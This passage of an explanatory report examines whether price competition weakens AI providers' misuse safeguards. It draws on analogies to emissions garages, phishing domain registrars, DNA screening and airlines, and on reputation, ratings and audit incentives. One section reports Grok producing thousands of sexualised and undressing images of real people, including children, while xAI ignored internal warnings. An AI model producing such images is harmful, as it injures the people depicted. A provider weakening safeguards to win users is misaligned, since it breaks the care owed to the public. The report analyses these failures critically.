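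Garages in busy areas might pass more cars for reasons other than competition, so the researchers looked for cases where competition should make no difference. They found 442 garages that test only their owner's vehicles, such as a police department's garage. These garages have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages, did not rise with more competition either.

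A difference in the rules for older and newer cars provided more direct evidence of cheating. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes, but this also resets several self-checks that the car completes only after further driving. Cars up to model year 2000 can pass with two incomplete checks and newer ones with only one, so erasing the codes works better on older cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones.

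New garages, which had few loyal customers and could not offer an introductory price, responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. State inspectors carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, some undercover, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, but did not stop the leniency. Bennett and colleagues caution that they cannot be certain competition caused the pattern, because the number of rivals a garage faces is not random.

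Like car owners, AI customers who are tired of refusals can switch to a laxer seller. But a garage can satisfy the owner of a polluting car only by letting the pollution continue, while an AI provider can make its filter more accurate, which pleases honest customers without helping criminals.

The study also cannot show the effect of falling prices, because the state set the price. The researchers compared garages on either side of the line between the $11 and $27 zones and found no clear difference in how competition affected leniency. They suggest that fixing a low price may encourage cheating by removing legitimate ways to compete. If so, a seller that can cut its price has less need to win customers by being lax.

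### Domain names

A fraudster who builds a fake bank website needs a domain name, such as example.com, and has to keep buying new ones as the old ones end up on blocklists. Companies called registrars sell domain names, sometimes for less than a dollar. As with AI misuse, the criminal is one of the seller's customers and looks much like the honest ones.

*INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, examined which registrars fraudsters prefer. The researchers collected 14,474 domains that fraudsters had registered for phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money) and that appeared on phishing blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. They recorded the prices and services of the 31 registrars involved, and tested the registrars' checks by opening accounts with faulty details and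 trying to order names such as "facebook-login-page". Two registrars blocked such names, and only six confirmed that a customer's phone number worked.

They then compared 1,066 combinations of registrar and domain ending (such as .com or .top) to see which features were associated with more phishing. Each figure in the table is adjusted for the other measured features.

| Feature | Difference in number of phishing domains |
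|---|---|
| Price $1 lower | 6.6% more |
| Discount $1 larger | 49% more |
| Free web hosting | 88% more |
| Software access (an API) for creating accounts or registering domains | 401% more |
| Restrictions on who may register | 63% fewer |
| Email or phone check before purchase | 70% fewer |

The study's abstract attributes the 49% increase to any one-dollar fall in the fee, but in the results that figure applies to discounts, and the ordinary price has a much smaller effect. By these figures, a registrar would have about 67% more phishing domains if it charged $2 instead of $10, and five times as many if it let customers automate their purchases.

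Even the 6.6% may be too high an estimate of how much low prices appeal to criminals in particular. Cheap registrars probably sell more domains of every kind, and the 14 features in this comparison do not include a registrar's size. A second analysis accounted for this by comparing the phishing domains with about 15,400 legitimate ones. Price no longer made a significant difference, which suggests that low prices attract honest and dishonest customers in similar proportions. A $10 discount still raised the odds that a domain was malicious by about 14%, and restrictions still lowered them by about 19%.

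Phishing domains cost less on average, at about $4.71 compared with $8.62 for legitimate ones, according to CADE's *ICANN’s new study examines attacker preferences in domain registration*. But that comparison does not separate the effect of a low price from the effects of the discounts and lax rules that may come with it. Discounts usually apply only to the first year, so they may appeal more to fraudsters, who will have abandoned the domain by then, than to honest businesses, which have to consider the renewal fee.

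How quickly a registrar took down malicious domains was almost unrelated to how many it attracted. Phishing domains stayed up for an average of 70 minutes if the researchers reported them and 61 minutes if they did not. An hour can be long enough to steal passwords. When AI misuse succeeds this quickly, closing the account afterwards may likewise deter it less than checking the customer beforehand.

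China's registry for .cn domains once raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10 and tightened its identity checks. Spammers moved to other domain endings, according to earlier research that Nosyk and colleagues cite. The registry made both changes together, so it is unclear which one drove the spammers away. In either case, a seller can protect its own service without protecting the public much if criminals can switch to another seller.

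The comparison with AI is imperfect because a registrar sells a name and does not see what the customer puts on the website, whereas an AI provider processes every request and can filter it. Most people who buy a domain also don't need software access, but it is the main product that AI providers sell to businesses. And the study compares registrars over a few months, so it shows which ones criminals prefer, not whether registrars weaken their checks when prices fall. ICANN's plan to allow new domain endings from 2027 may provide a better test. CircleID's *Cybercriminals Are Driving Significant Domain Name Market Demand* warns that the extra supply will increase price pressure and worsen abuse unless sellers do more to prevent it.

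### Made-to-order DNA

Biologists can send a DNA sequence to a supplier and receive the molecule by post. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from chemicals, which showed that someone might order the parts of a dangerous virus the same way. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that by the mid-2000s private organisations had written software that suppliers could use voluntarily to screen orders. To screen an order, a supplier compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is.

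Some suppliers have screened DNA orders for around two decades, even as DNA has become much cheaper to make. Laboratories had little reason to pay for screening, so the suppliers must have had other motives. The timing suggests they worried about misuse, and perhaps about the harm a single attack would do to a young industry.

The cost of screening is unclear because suppliers rarely publish it. They have to run the software, employ people who can judge a suspicious sequence, and check customers' credentials. As with AI filters, these costs become a larger share of the price as the price falls, unless screening gets cheaper too.

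It is also unclear how much of the market screens voluntarily. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or DNA-making machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030, so the current share is presumably lower (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The share of companies that screen is also a poor measure of risk, because an attacker may need only one careless supplier.

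For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want companies and governments to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let a suspicious order through. Such secrecy would help AI providers less, because attackers can test an AI filter themselves, while a suspicious DNA order gives the supplier a name and a delivery address.

The US government made DNA screening much more formal on 5 November 2026, with a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening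 systems. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover laboratories that use only private money, so suppliers that serve only those laboratories can still skip screening. Its preamble acknowledges, as NTI notes, that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. Large American suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole US market, which would remove the responsible firms' disadvantage. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) attributes screening's political momentum partly to industry support and bipartisan concern about national security.

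Congress has not passed such a law. A Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require all suppliers that sell to US customers to screen, and would test them with audits and simulated attacks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A House bill introduced on 31 August is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

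Universal screening would leave gaps too. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*, cites a warning from MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt that an attacker could order many short pieces of DNA from different suppliers and join them together. A hacker who splits a job among several AI providers exploits the same weakness, because no single seller sees the whole plan.

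Some laboratories own benchtop machines that make DNA on site, much as some AI users run open-weight models on their own computers. The new policy requires new machines to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. According to the report in Chinese, this requirement does not cover the many machines already in use. Built-in restrictions are even harder to enforce on open-weight models, because users can retrain them.

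The comparison's main weakness is that screening DNA orders is easier than screening AI requests. A DNA supplier can hold an order for a few days while someone examines it, and few honest customers order anything that resembles a dangerous pathogen. An AI provider has to decide in seconds, and a request for help with a security flaw may come from either an attacker or a defender. The history of DNA screening shows that some firms will keep paying for a safeguard that protects strangers. But without figures on how screening changed as DNA got cheaper, we cannot tell how much of that protection price competition removed.

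### Airlines

Before 1978 the US government controlled air fares and largely prevented airlines from competing on price. When it stopped, critics expected safety to suffer. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes the attorney Paul Stephen Dempsey, who wrote in 1990 that "intense price competition" had harmed safety. The deregulation was economic, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to set and enforce safety rules.

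In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether an airline that earned less one year had more accidents the next. She defined an accident as an event involving death, serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. She adjusted for flight length, the airline's experience, its share of international flights and Alaska's harsh conditions.

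An operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) that was 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate was fairly imprecise, but the link became stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. The link is therefore hard to explain by some airlines having managers who are good at both profit and safety.

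The link was strongest for smaller airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2 to 3% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect for the largest airlines. Accidents are rare enough that this difference between small and large airlines could be chance, so she also examined incidents, which are hazardous events that do not cause serious harm. In data from 1981 to 1986, an extra point of margin was associated with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines. Higher profits were associated with slightly more reported incidents at large airlines, perhaps because airlines differed in how they reported them.

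Rose suggests that small airlines may differ because they find it harder to borrow when money is short, or because the FAA watches large airlines more closely and leaves them less freedom to cut safety spending. AI providers with thin markups could face similar financial pressure, and small providers that host open-weight models have no equivalent of the FAA to stop them from cutting safeguards.

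Yet Rose found no rise in accident risk after 1978. In one version of her analysis, the accident rate fell about 7% a year over the whole period, as aircraft and air traffic control improved. A 7.6-point fall in an airline's margin would have offset roughly one year of that improvement. Declining margins could therefore have caused some deaths even as flying became safer overall.

A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates the link with profit. It found that airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU, where the study's author, Madsen, worked. He suggested that managers close to a financial target may cut safety spending without consciously deciding to. If so, the airlines most likely to cut safety spending are those that could meet their target by saving a little more.

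Passengers cannot inspect an airline's maintenance, and airlines rarely advertise their safety. Savage, an economist who studies transport, argues that in theory airlines should offer different levels of safety at different prices, but that market failures leave the main carriers similarly safe. But passengers do learn about crashes, and pilots share the risk because they fly on the same aircraft. By contrast, when a criminal misuses an AI model, the provider's customers and employees are usually safe, and the public may never find out which model the criminal used.

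### Where protection fell and where it held

None of these studies shows that lower prices by themselves weakened protection. The state fixed the price of emissions tests, price did not distinguish phishing domains from legitimate ones, and flying kept getting safer after fares were deregulated. There is stronger evidence for two narrower dangers, that sellers become lax when their customers want them to be and that small firms may take more risks when their profits shrink.

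Competition can improve safety. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes research in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms that misbehaved did worse in the market afterward, but the effect was significant only where they faced competition. This discipline requires customers to learn about the misconduct and dislike it. Passengers would leave an airline they thought dangerous, but the owner of a polluting car has good reason to return to the garage that passed it on its emissions test.

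Inspection helps most when failures are hard to hide. An unsafe airline may eventually have a crash, which investigators can trace to its cause. A garage that passes a polluting car adds a little to the city's smog, and no victim can identify the garage. New York had to catch garages in the act, and many kept cheating. AI misuse is usually closer to the garage case, because the harm is hard to trace to the provider whose safeguards failed.

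A safeguard is also more likely to survive if it rarely hinders honest customers, as with DNA screening. By that standard, filters against biological and chemical weapons have good prospects, since Anthropic's are cheap to run and rarely block anything. Filters against hacking are more vulnerable because they hinder honest customers such as Hugging Face.

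## Reputation, ratings and audits

Concern for its reputation may stop an AI provider from quietly cutting safeguards that its customers cannot check. This works only if the provider has profits worth protecting and customers who would leave if they found out.

### When a good name is worth protecting

In 1981 the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued that a seller will maintain hidden quality only if it earns enough on each sale that losing future customers would cost more than cheating would save. Carl Shapiro's 1983 model explains why competition need not remove that markup. A new seller has to offer good products at the price of bad ones until buyers trust it, and the later markup repays this investment. An unusually low price is therefore a warning to buyers, because a seller that earns almost nothing on each sale has little to lose by cheating.

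Both theories are about products whose quality buyers discover by using them. Buyers do not discover weak misuse safeguards this way, so they have to hear about them from someone else, such as a reporter, a tester or the victim of an attack.

A short calculation gives the condition for AI safeguards. Suppose a provider sells the same amount every quarter at a markup of *m* per unit, and cutting safeguards would save it *s* per unit. Each quarter there is a chance *q* that customers discover the cut and leave for good. A dollar next quarter is worth *d* dollars today, where *d* is a little below 1. The future markup that the provider would lose is then worth

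*m* × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = *m* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

today. By cutting safeguards for one quarter, the provider gains *s* and runs a risk *q* of losing that whole amount. It keeps the safeguards if

*s* ≤ *m* × *q* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

If *d* is 0.95, the future is worth 19 quarters of markup. Using this value, the table shows the lowest quarterly chance of discovery that would keep the provider honest, depending on how customers react. It uses the earlier example with a serving cost of 1, where the safeguard costs either 0.24 or 0.01 per unit.

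| Saving from the cut | Markup | All customers leave for good | All leave for one year | One in ten leaves for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.20 | 6.3% | 34% | 63% |
| 0.24 | 0.05 | 25% | Certainty is not enough | Certainty is not enough |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.1% | 5.7% | 11% |

A price war that cuts the markup from 0.20 to 0.05 makes the required chance of discovery four times as high. For the expensive safeguard, the chance that customers find out within a year would have to rise from 23% to about 69%. A price cut that only passes on a lower serving cost doesn't weaken reputation in this way, because the markup stays the same. At either markup, a very small chance of discovery is enough to protect cheap filters, provided that customers react.

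Whether customers would leave a provider that cut its safeguards matters more than how likely they are to find out. If they learn of the cut and stay, the provider loses nothing. If they like the change because the model refuses less, the publicity may even attract customers. A small, anonymous reseller has even less to fear, since it can reopen under a new name.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Over 24 hours in early January, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, says Grok generated 23,000 or more sexualised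 images of children, a figure extrapolated from a sample.

The images were certain to be discovered because Grok posted them on a public network. Yet the data show no loss of users. Kantrowitz (2026) reported that downloads surged just as the news broke. Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Its share had been 1.9% a year earlier, so Grok was growing quickly before the scandal and might have gained users in January anyway.

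xAI limited the feature after several countries banned or restricted Grok. By April, monthly downloads had fallen to 8.3 million, nearly 60% below their January peak, according to Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead*. If the scandal itself had driven people away, downloads should have fallen in January. The timing is consistent with users coming for the feature and losing interest when xAI restricted it, although downloads of any fashionable app tend to fade.

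xAI had reason to expect that laxity would attract users. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, reported that the company embraced sexual material as part of a push for growth and ignored internal warnings. Two former employees told the technology publication The Information that more than half of Grok's traffic involved adult content, according to Herald Corp. Some users reportedly sent such requests to Grok's coding model because it was cheaper. Much adult content is legal and harms nobody else, but a company with this audience may well lose more customers by tightening its filters than by leaving them loose.

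The effect on revenue is harder to judge, because most people who download a chatbot never pay for it. Republic World cites a survey of 260,000 Americans in which 0.174% paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026. xAI therefore had little subscription income to lose.

Business partners could have punished xAI more severely. Three US senators wrote to Apple and Google asking them to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Musk dealt with the problem (Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Removal would have immediately cut xAI off from new phone users. Instead, Grok rose in the stores' rankings, according to Molla's *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google’s app store rankings*, which adds that critics thought both companies had removed other apps for lesser offenses.

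SpaceX, which had bought xAI, warned investors in a filing for its planned public share sale that Grok's "Spicy" mode brought "heightened risks, including reputational harm", MLex reported. SpaceX also warned that investigations into xAI could limit its access to markets, and had set aside $530 million for possible losses in court. Only some of that money relates to complaints about Grok, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. As MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* points out, companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what SpaceX expected to lose.

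Regulators reacted faster than customers but have been slow to finish. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and was still gathering evidence in October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. During the investigation, Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it. Publicity alone was less effective. In June, months after xAI had promised to improve, an investigation found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) reported that in July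 a British member of parliament asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards.

Grok is an extreme case because the users wanted what the missing safeguard would have blocked. Most customers of a provider with weak filters against hacking do not want to hack anyone, so they would have little reason to celebrate a scandal, though perhaps not much reason to leave either.

DeepSeek is a weaker test of how customers treat a low-cost provider, because its case involves poor safety marks rather than a notorious incident. Its R1 model came 16th of 20 in a 2025 safety test, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gave the company a failing grade in July 2026. Chinese models still dominated use on OpenRouter that summer, but customers may not have known about the grades. A customer who wanted to punish DeepSeek could also leave its service and use the same model through another host.

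### When the whole industry takes the blame

People often cannot tell which model a criminal used, so they may blame AI companies in general. A scandal at one company can then lead to lost customers or stricter laws for all of them.

Shared reputational damage gives careful firms a reason to worry about careless ones, but gives careless firms little reason to improve. Suppose a serious attack would cost ten equal-sized providers a total of $100 million in lost business, spread evenly. The provider whose weak filter allowed the attack would lose only $10 million. If a better filter cost $15 million and would certainly prevent the attack, that provider would not buy it, even though the industry would save a net $85 million.

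Firms in this position sometimes police each other. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. These companies had the advantage of being few, well known and unable to leave the business quickly. The largest AI developers share these traits, but a small company that hosts open-weight models does not, and it can benefit from the industry's reputation without contributing to it.

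Customers have shown little sign so far of punishing the industry as a group. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini kept growing after the Grok scandal. The scandal's wider effect is more likely to come through politics. The European Union's ban on AI nudification tools, which took effect in the first week of December 2026, applies to careful companies as well as careless ones.

### Why good firms might disclose, and why many do not

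A provider with strong safeguards might voluntarily publish evidence of them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers how such disclosures could eventually force almost every seller to disclose.

If five providers have safeguards that would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 in an honest test, and none publishes its score, buyers assume the average, 50. The best provider gains by publishing its 90. Buyers then assume that the other four average 40, so the provider with 70 publishes too. The remaining three average 30, so the provider with 50 also gains by publishing, and then the one with 30 does. Only the worst provider stays silent, and buyers can infer from this that it is the worst.

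The argument depends on buyers paying more for a higher score. If they don't, even the provider that scored 90 gains nothing by publishing, and the process never starts. Buyers must also trust the published scores and notice when a provider hasn't published one. Some providers may not publish because they never ran the test, and buyers who allow for this will judge them less harshly. Describing a filter in detail may also help attackers get around it, although a provider can usually publish how often its filter fails without explaining how to make it fail.

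*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers voluntarily disclose about the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, a document that describes the model. About three-quarters of the models had fields on safety, but only 21% had an acceptable use policy.

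Chae and colleagues found essentially no relationship between a model's downloads and how often its card mentioned safety and related topics, which suggests that users do not reward disclosure. The amount of documentation depended mainly on who had built the model. Meta and Google wrote a lot about safety, while the cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained much less.

The study's measure was crude, because counting words about safety does not show how safe a model is, and people who download a model pay nothing for it. Even the cards that covered safety often gave only general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without describing a test or its results. A careless developer can write such a warning as easily as a careful one.

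Some companies disclose much more. Anthropic published how often its weapons filters block harmless requests and how many weaknesses testers found in them. It may have had readers other than customers in mind, such as regulators, researchers and potential hires. Disclosure can be worthwhile if it impresses any of them, even if no customers pay for it.

### Public safety ratings

An outside rating can spare buyers the work of comparing documents. The best known is probably the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades companies on 37 indicators in six areas. None of the nine companies in the July edition got better than a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where a C is 2 and a B is 3, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. According to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), xAI, DeepSeek and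 Mistral failed.

The overall grade covers much more than misuse. Ten of the 37 indicators concern how openly a company shares information, and four concern its plans for preventing an existential catastrophe, on which no company scored above a D+. Nine concern current harms, where grades ranged from B− to F. A buyer cannot tell from the grade whether a provider's filters would stop a hacker. eWEEK similarly notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

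The index also grades companies rather than services. A buyer choosing among ten hosts of a DeepSeek model would find DeepSeek's grade but nothing about the hosts' own filters or account checks.

There is no good evidence that customers use the index to choose a provider. It may influence the companies more directly. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five companies had answered the index's survey for the first time for the December 2025 edition. But answering a survey is easier than keeping an expensive promise. The July reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026). These were the four highest-ranked companies, and a company that cares mainly about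 its rank has little to fear from weakening a promise if its closest rivals do the same.

A newer rating is closer to what buyers need. On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, launched a safety index that scores individual models on whether they refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether common tricks can get round a model's refusals (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The firm hopes the index will help people choose a model.

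The index also penalises false refusals, so even a customer who doesn't care about harm to others has some reason to consult it. A provider cannot score well simply by refusing everything or by answering everything. But the index does not cover account checks or monitoring after use, so a provider could cut either without affecting its score.

Ratings should have more influence where buyers want protection for themselves or their families. In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that advises parents, rated Grok unsafe for teenagers because it was poor at identifying users under 18 and had weak safeguards. Parents who trust that rating have a reason to act on it, even if they have never thought about how Grok treats other people's photographs.

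### How noisy a ranking can be

Even an honest rating can mislead if the test behind it is too small. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) tested models with 25 prompts in each of ten areas, including fraud, illegal activity, copyright and unqualified medical advice. An AI system judged whether each answer was safe. Contreras removed 24 prompts that the AI judge had assessed inconsistently, leaving 226. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 gave the highest share of safe answers, averaging 86.2%, and Cohere's Command R gave the lowest, averaging 52.4%.

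When Contreras compared the models two at a time, he found no statistically significant difference between any pair, not even the top and bottom models, which were 34 points apart. His analysis treated each model as having ten scores, one per area, and these varied widely. Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, scored 100% in its best area and 45.5% in its worst. He also set a high bar for calling a gap real, because 20 models make 190 pairs and some of those will show large gaps by chance.

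Contreras attributes the result to the small sample rather than to the models being equally safe, and he is probably right. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would very likely have shown a difference between them. But a buyer should not rely on the order of the top five models, which were within one point of one another.

An average score can also hide what the buyer wants to know. Models averaged 91.8% on malicious uses such as phishing and scams, but only 24.3% on protecting privacy and refusing to impersonate real people, their worst area. Much of the difference between models therefore came from areas that have little to do with crime.

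Larger tests would solve part of this problem. Suppose a provider loosens a filter so that it blocks 90% of harmful requests instead of 95%. A tester who sends 100 requests before the change and another 100 after it usually cannot tell the drop from chance. A tester who sends 1,000 each time will almost always detect it. Tests of that size are cheap at current prices, so frequent independent testing could greatly raise the chance of discovery, *q*, but it would do nothing to make customers leave.

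### Who pays the auditor

Outside testers can examine only what a company sells, while an auditor can go inside and check how many reviewers it employs, which accounts they look at and whether the filter reads every answer. Certification like that in the two-firm model depends on auditors doing this work honestly. But companies often choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor who reports too many problems may not get hired again.

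Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit.

The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 factories for two years. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings retaken as a check. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories polluted less.

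The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. An auditor who receives a fixed fee and does not expect to be rechecked might do less work. The factories also knew that the regulator could punish them, whereas an AI provider that fails a voluntary audit may face no penalty and can keep the result private. Still, the basic conflict of interest is the same as in New York's emissions garages, where car owners chose who tested their cars.

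Rechecking is harder when the buyer of audits cannot recognise good work. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a government that wants thorough audits of AI companies but cannot tell good auditors from bad ones. The companies can, and they behave safely only when the auditor is good. In the model, a good auditor spends one unit more than a bad one and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while a bad one catches none.

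A flat payment to every auditor achieves nothing, because bad auditors also receive it and have lower costs. A bounty for each unsafe company caught also fails. When a company knows a good auditor is coming, it acts safely, so the auditor catches no one and loses the 1 unit it invested, while a bad auditor breaks even. Good auditors therefore stop investing, and the companies become unsafe again.

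Bova and colleagues propose paying every auditor and taking the money back if the auditor is later found to have missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, a good auditor whose clients behave keeps the payment and earns 0.2 after costs of 1. A bad auditor's clients misbehave, so the auditor returns the payment and earns nothing. Any payment above 1 makes good auditing worthwhile.

This works in the model because the government discovers every failure that an auditor missed. It would often fail to discover missed failures involving AI misuse, which is hard to trace. If the government discovered only one missed failure in ten, a bad auditor would keep the payment 90% of the time, and the payment would have to exceed 10 instead of 1 for thorough work to be profitable. The model also concerns companies racing to develop new AI, and its results are weaker when there are only about ten such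 companies. A government could raise the discovery rate by sending its own testers to repeat some of the auditors' work, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

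## What business and government customers demand

A large company or government agency can test a model before buying it, negotiate the contract and take millions of dollars of business elsewhere. These customers could support safeguards that individuals ignore, provided they want them.

### Customers who pay for accidents

Businesses have reason to pay for safety when failures cost them money. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that answer customers with a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and the provider loses nothing directly. The model has four steps:

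1. The provider decides how much safety work to do, such as extra training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety work to add for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to sell.

Suppose that doubling the safety work behind a chatbot halves the cost of its accidents, which is one case of Tsoy's more general formula. Each firm then wants a total of

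*T* = √(*bA*/λ),

where *b* measures how costly accidents are, *A* is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, and λ is the price of a unit of safety work. The firm subtracts what the provider has already done and does the rest itself. If *T* is 100 and the provider's work is worth 40, the firm adds 60. If the provider raises its contribution to 60, the firm adds only 40, and the chatbot is no safer. The provider makes it safer only by going beyond 100.

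Competition generally makes firms do more safety work than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The firm gains from this, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to firms with moderately similar products (0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1). It assumes that the provider does less safety work than the firms want, and it uses 100 for the level that two firms would choose.

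| Competing firms | Level that maximises industry profit | Level the firms choose | Best level once buyers' gains count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87 | 100 | 115 |
| 5 | 54 | 83 | 86 |
| 8 | 39 | 72 | 71 |

More competitors also leave each firm with less profit to protect, so the level they choose falls from 100 to 72. The level may rise again when there are very many firms, because the provider can then use one safety project for all of them. The last column shows what buyers gain from the product, excluding any harm they suffer from accidents.

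The provider may do too little safety work because it pays the full cost and gets only part of the benefit. Suppose extra training would cost it $7 million and save each of ten agencies $1 million. If both sides have equal bargaining power and the agencies pay a fixed subscription on top of the serving cost, the provider collects $5 million, half the total saving, so it skips the training. Together the agencies would be willing to pay the missing $2 million, but each one bargains separately, after the provider has made its decision.

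Charging by the token, as most API providers do, weakens the incentive further. A higher price per token raises an agency's cost for every extra sale, so an agency that accepts it loses business to rivals. If products are as similar as those in the table, the provider would collect only about $4.1 million.

When the agencies add their own safety work to the provider's, they make up for what the provider skips, so the shortfall makes safety more expensive but doesn't reduce it. If they leave all the safety work to the provider and compete fiercely, the provider may even do more than would maximise the industry's profit, because each agency will pay for an advantage over the others.

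None of this helps when the customer loses nothing from the harm, as with most misuse by a provider's other customers. Then *b* is zero, and a travel agency won't pay for any safety work to prevent that harm. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety work never makes the model less useful, but filters against misuse also refuse some legitimate requests.

The main model has only one provider. Tsoy argues that rival providers would lower the fees without changing the amount of safety work, as long as firms find it hard to switch. If switching were free, the providers would undercut one another until they earned nothing from their customers and left the market. The assumption that switching is hard may well fail for programmers, who can switch easily.

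Tsoy also concludes that if the law made the provider pay part of the accident costs that firms now bear, the provider would recover the money through higher fees and the amount of safety work would stay the same.

### What large customers check

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The two later went to court, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what the department had required of Anthropic. The department vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects, and it approved Claude separately for cloud security. The department and the cloud companies test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks before officials use it. Anthropic does not run or supervise these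 tests.

No individual could demand this much, but the checks protect the department's own information and missions. Businesses that buy software commonly ask for a SOC 2 report, a similar check on a smaller scale in which an auditor examines how the supplier protects its customers' data. A provider could satisfy both kinds of customer while a fraudster used another account to write scam messages.

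At least one international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), requires a company to assess how foreseeable misuse of its system could affect people and society. But the company largely decides how much protection is enough. A buyer can learn from a certificate that the provider has a process for considering misuse, but little about how often its filters fail.

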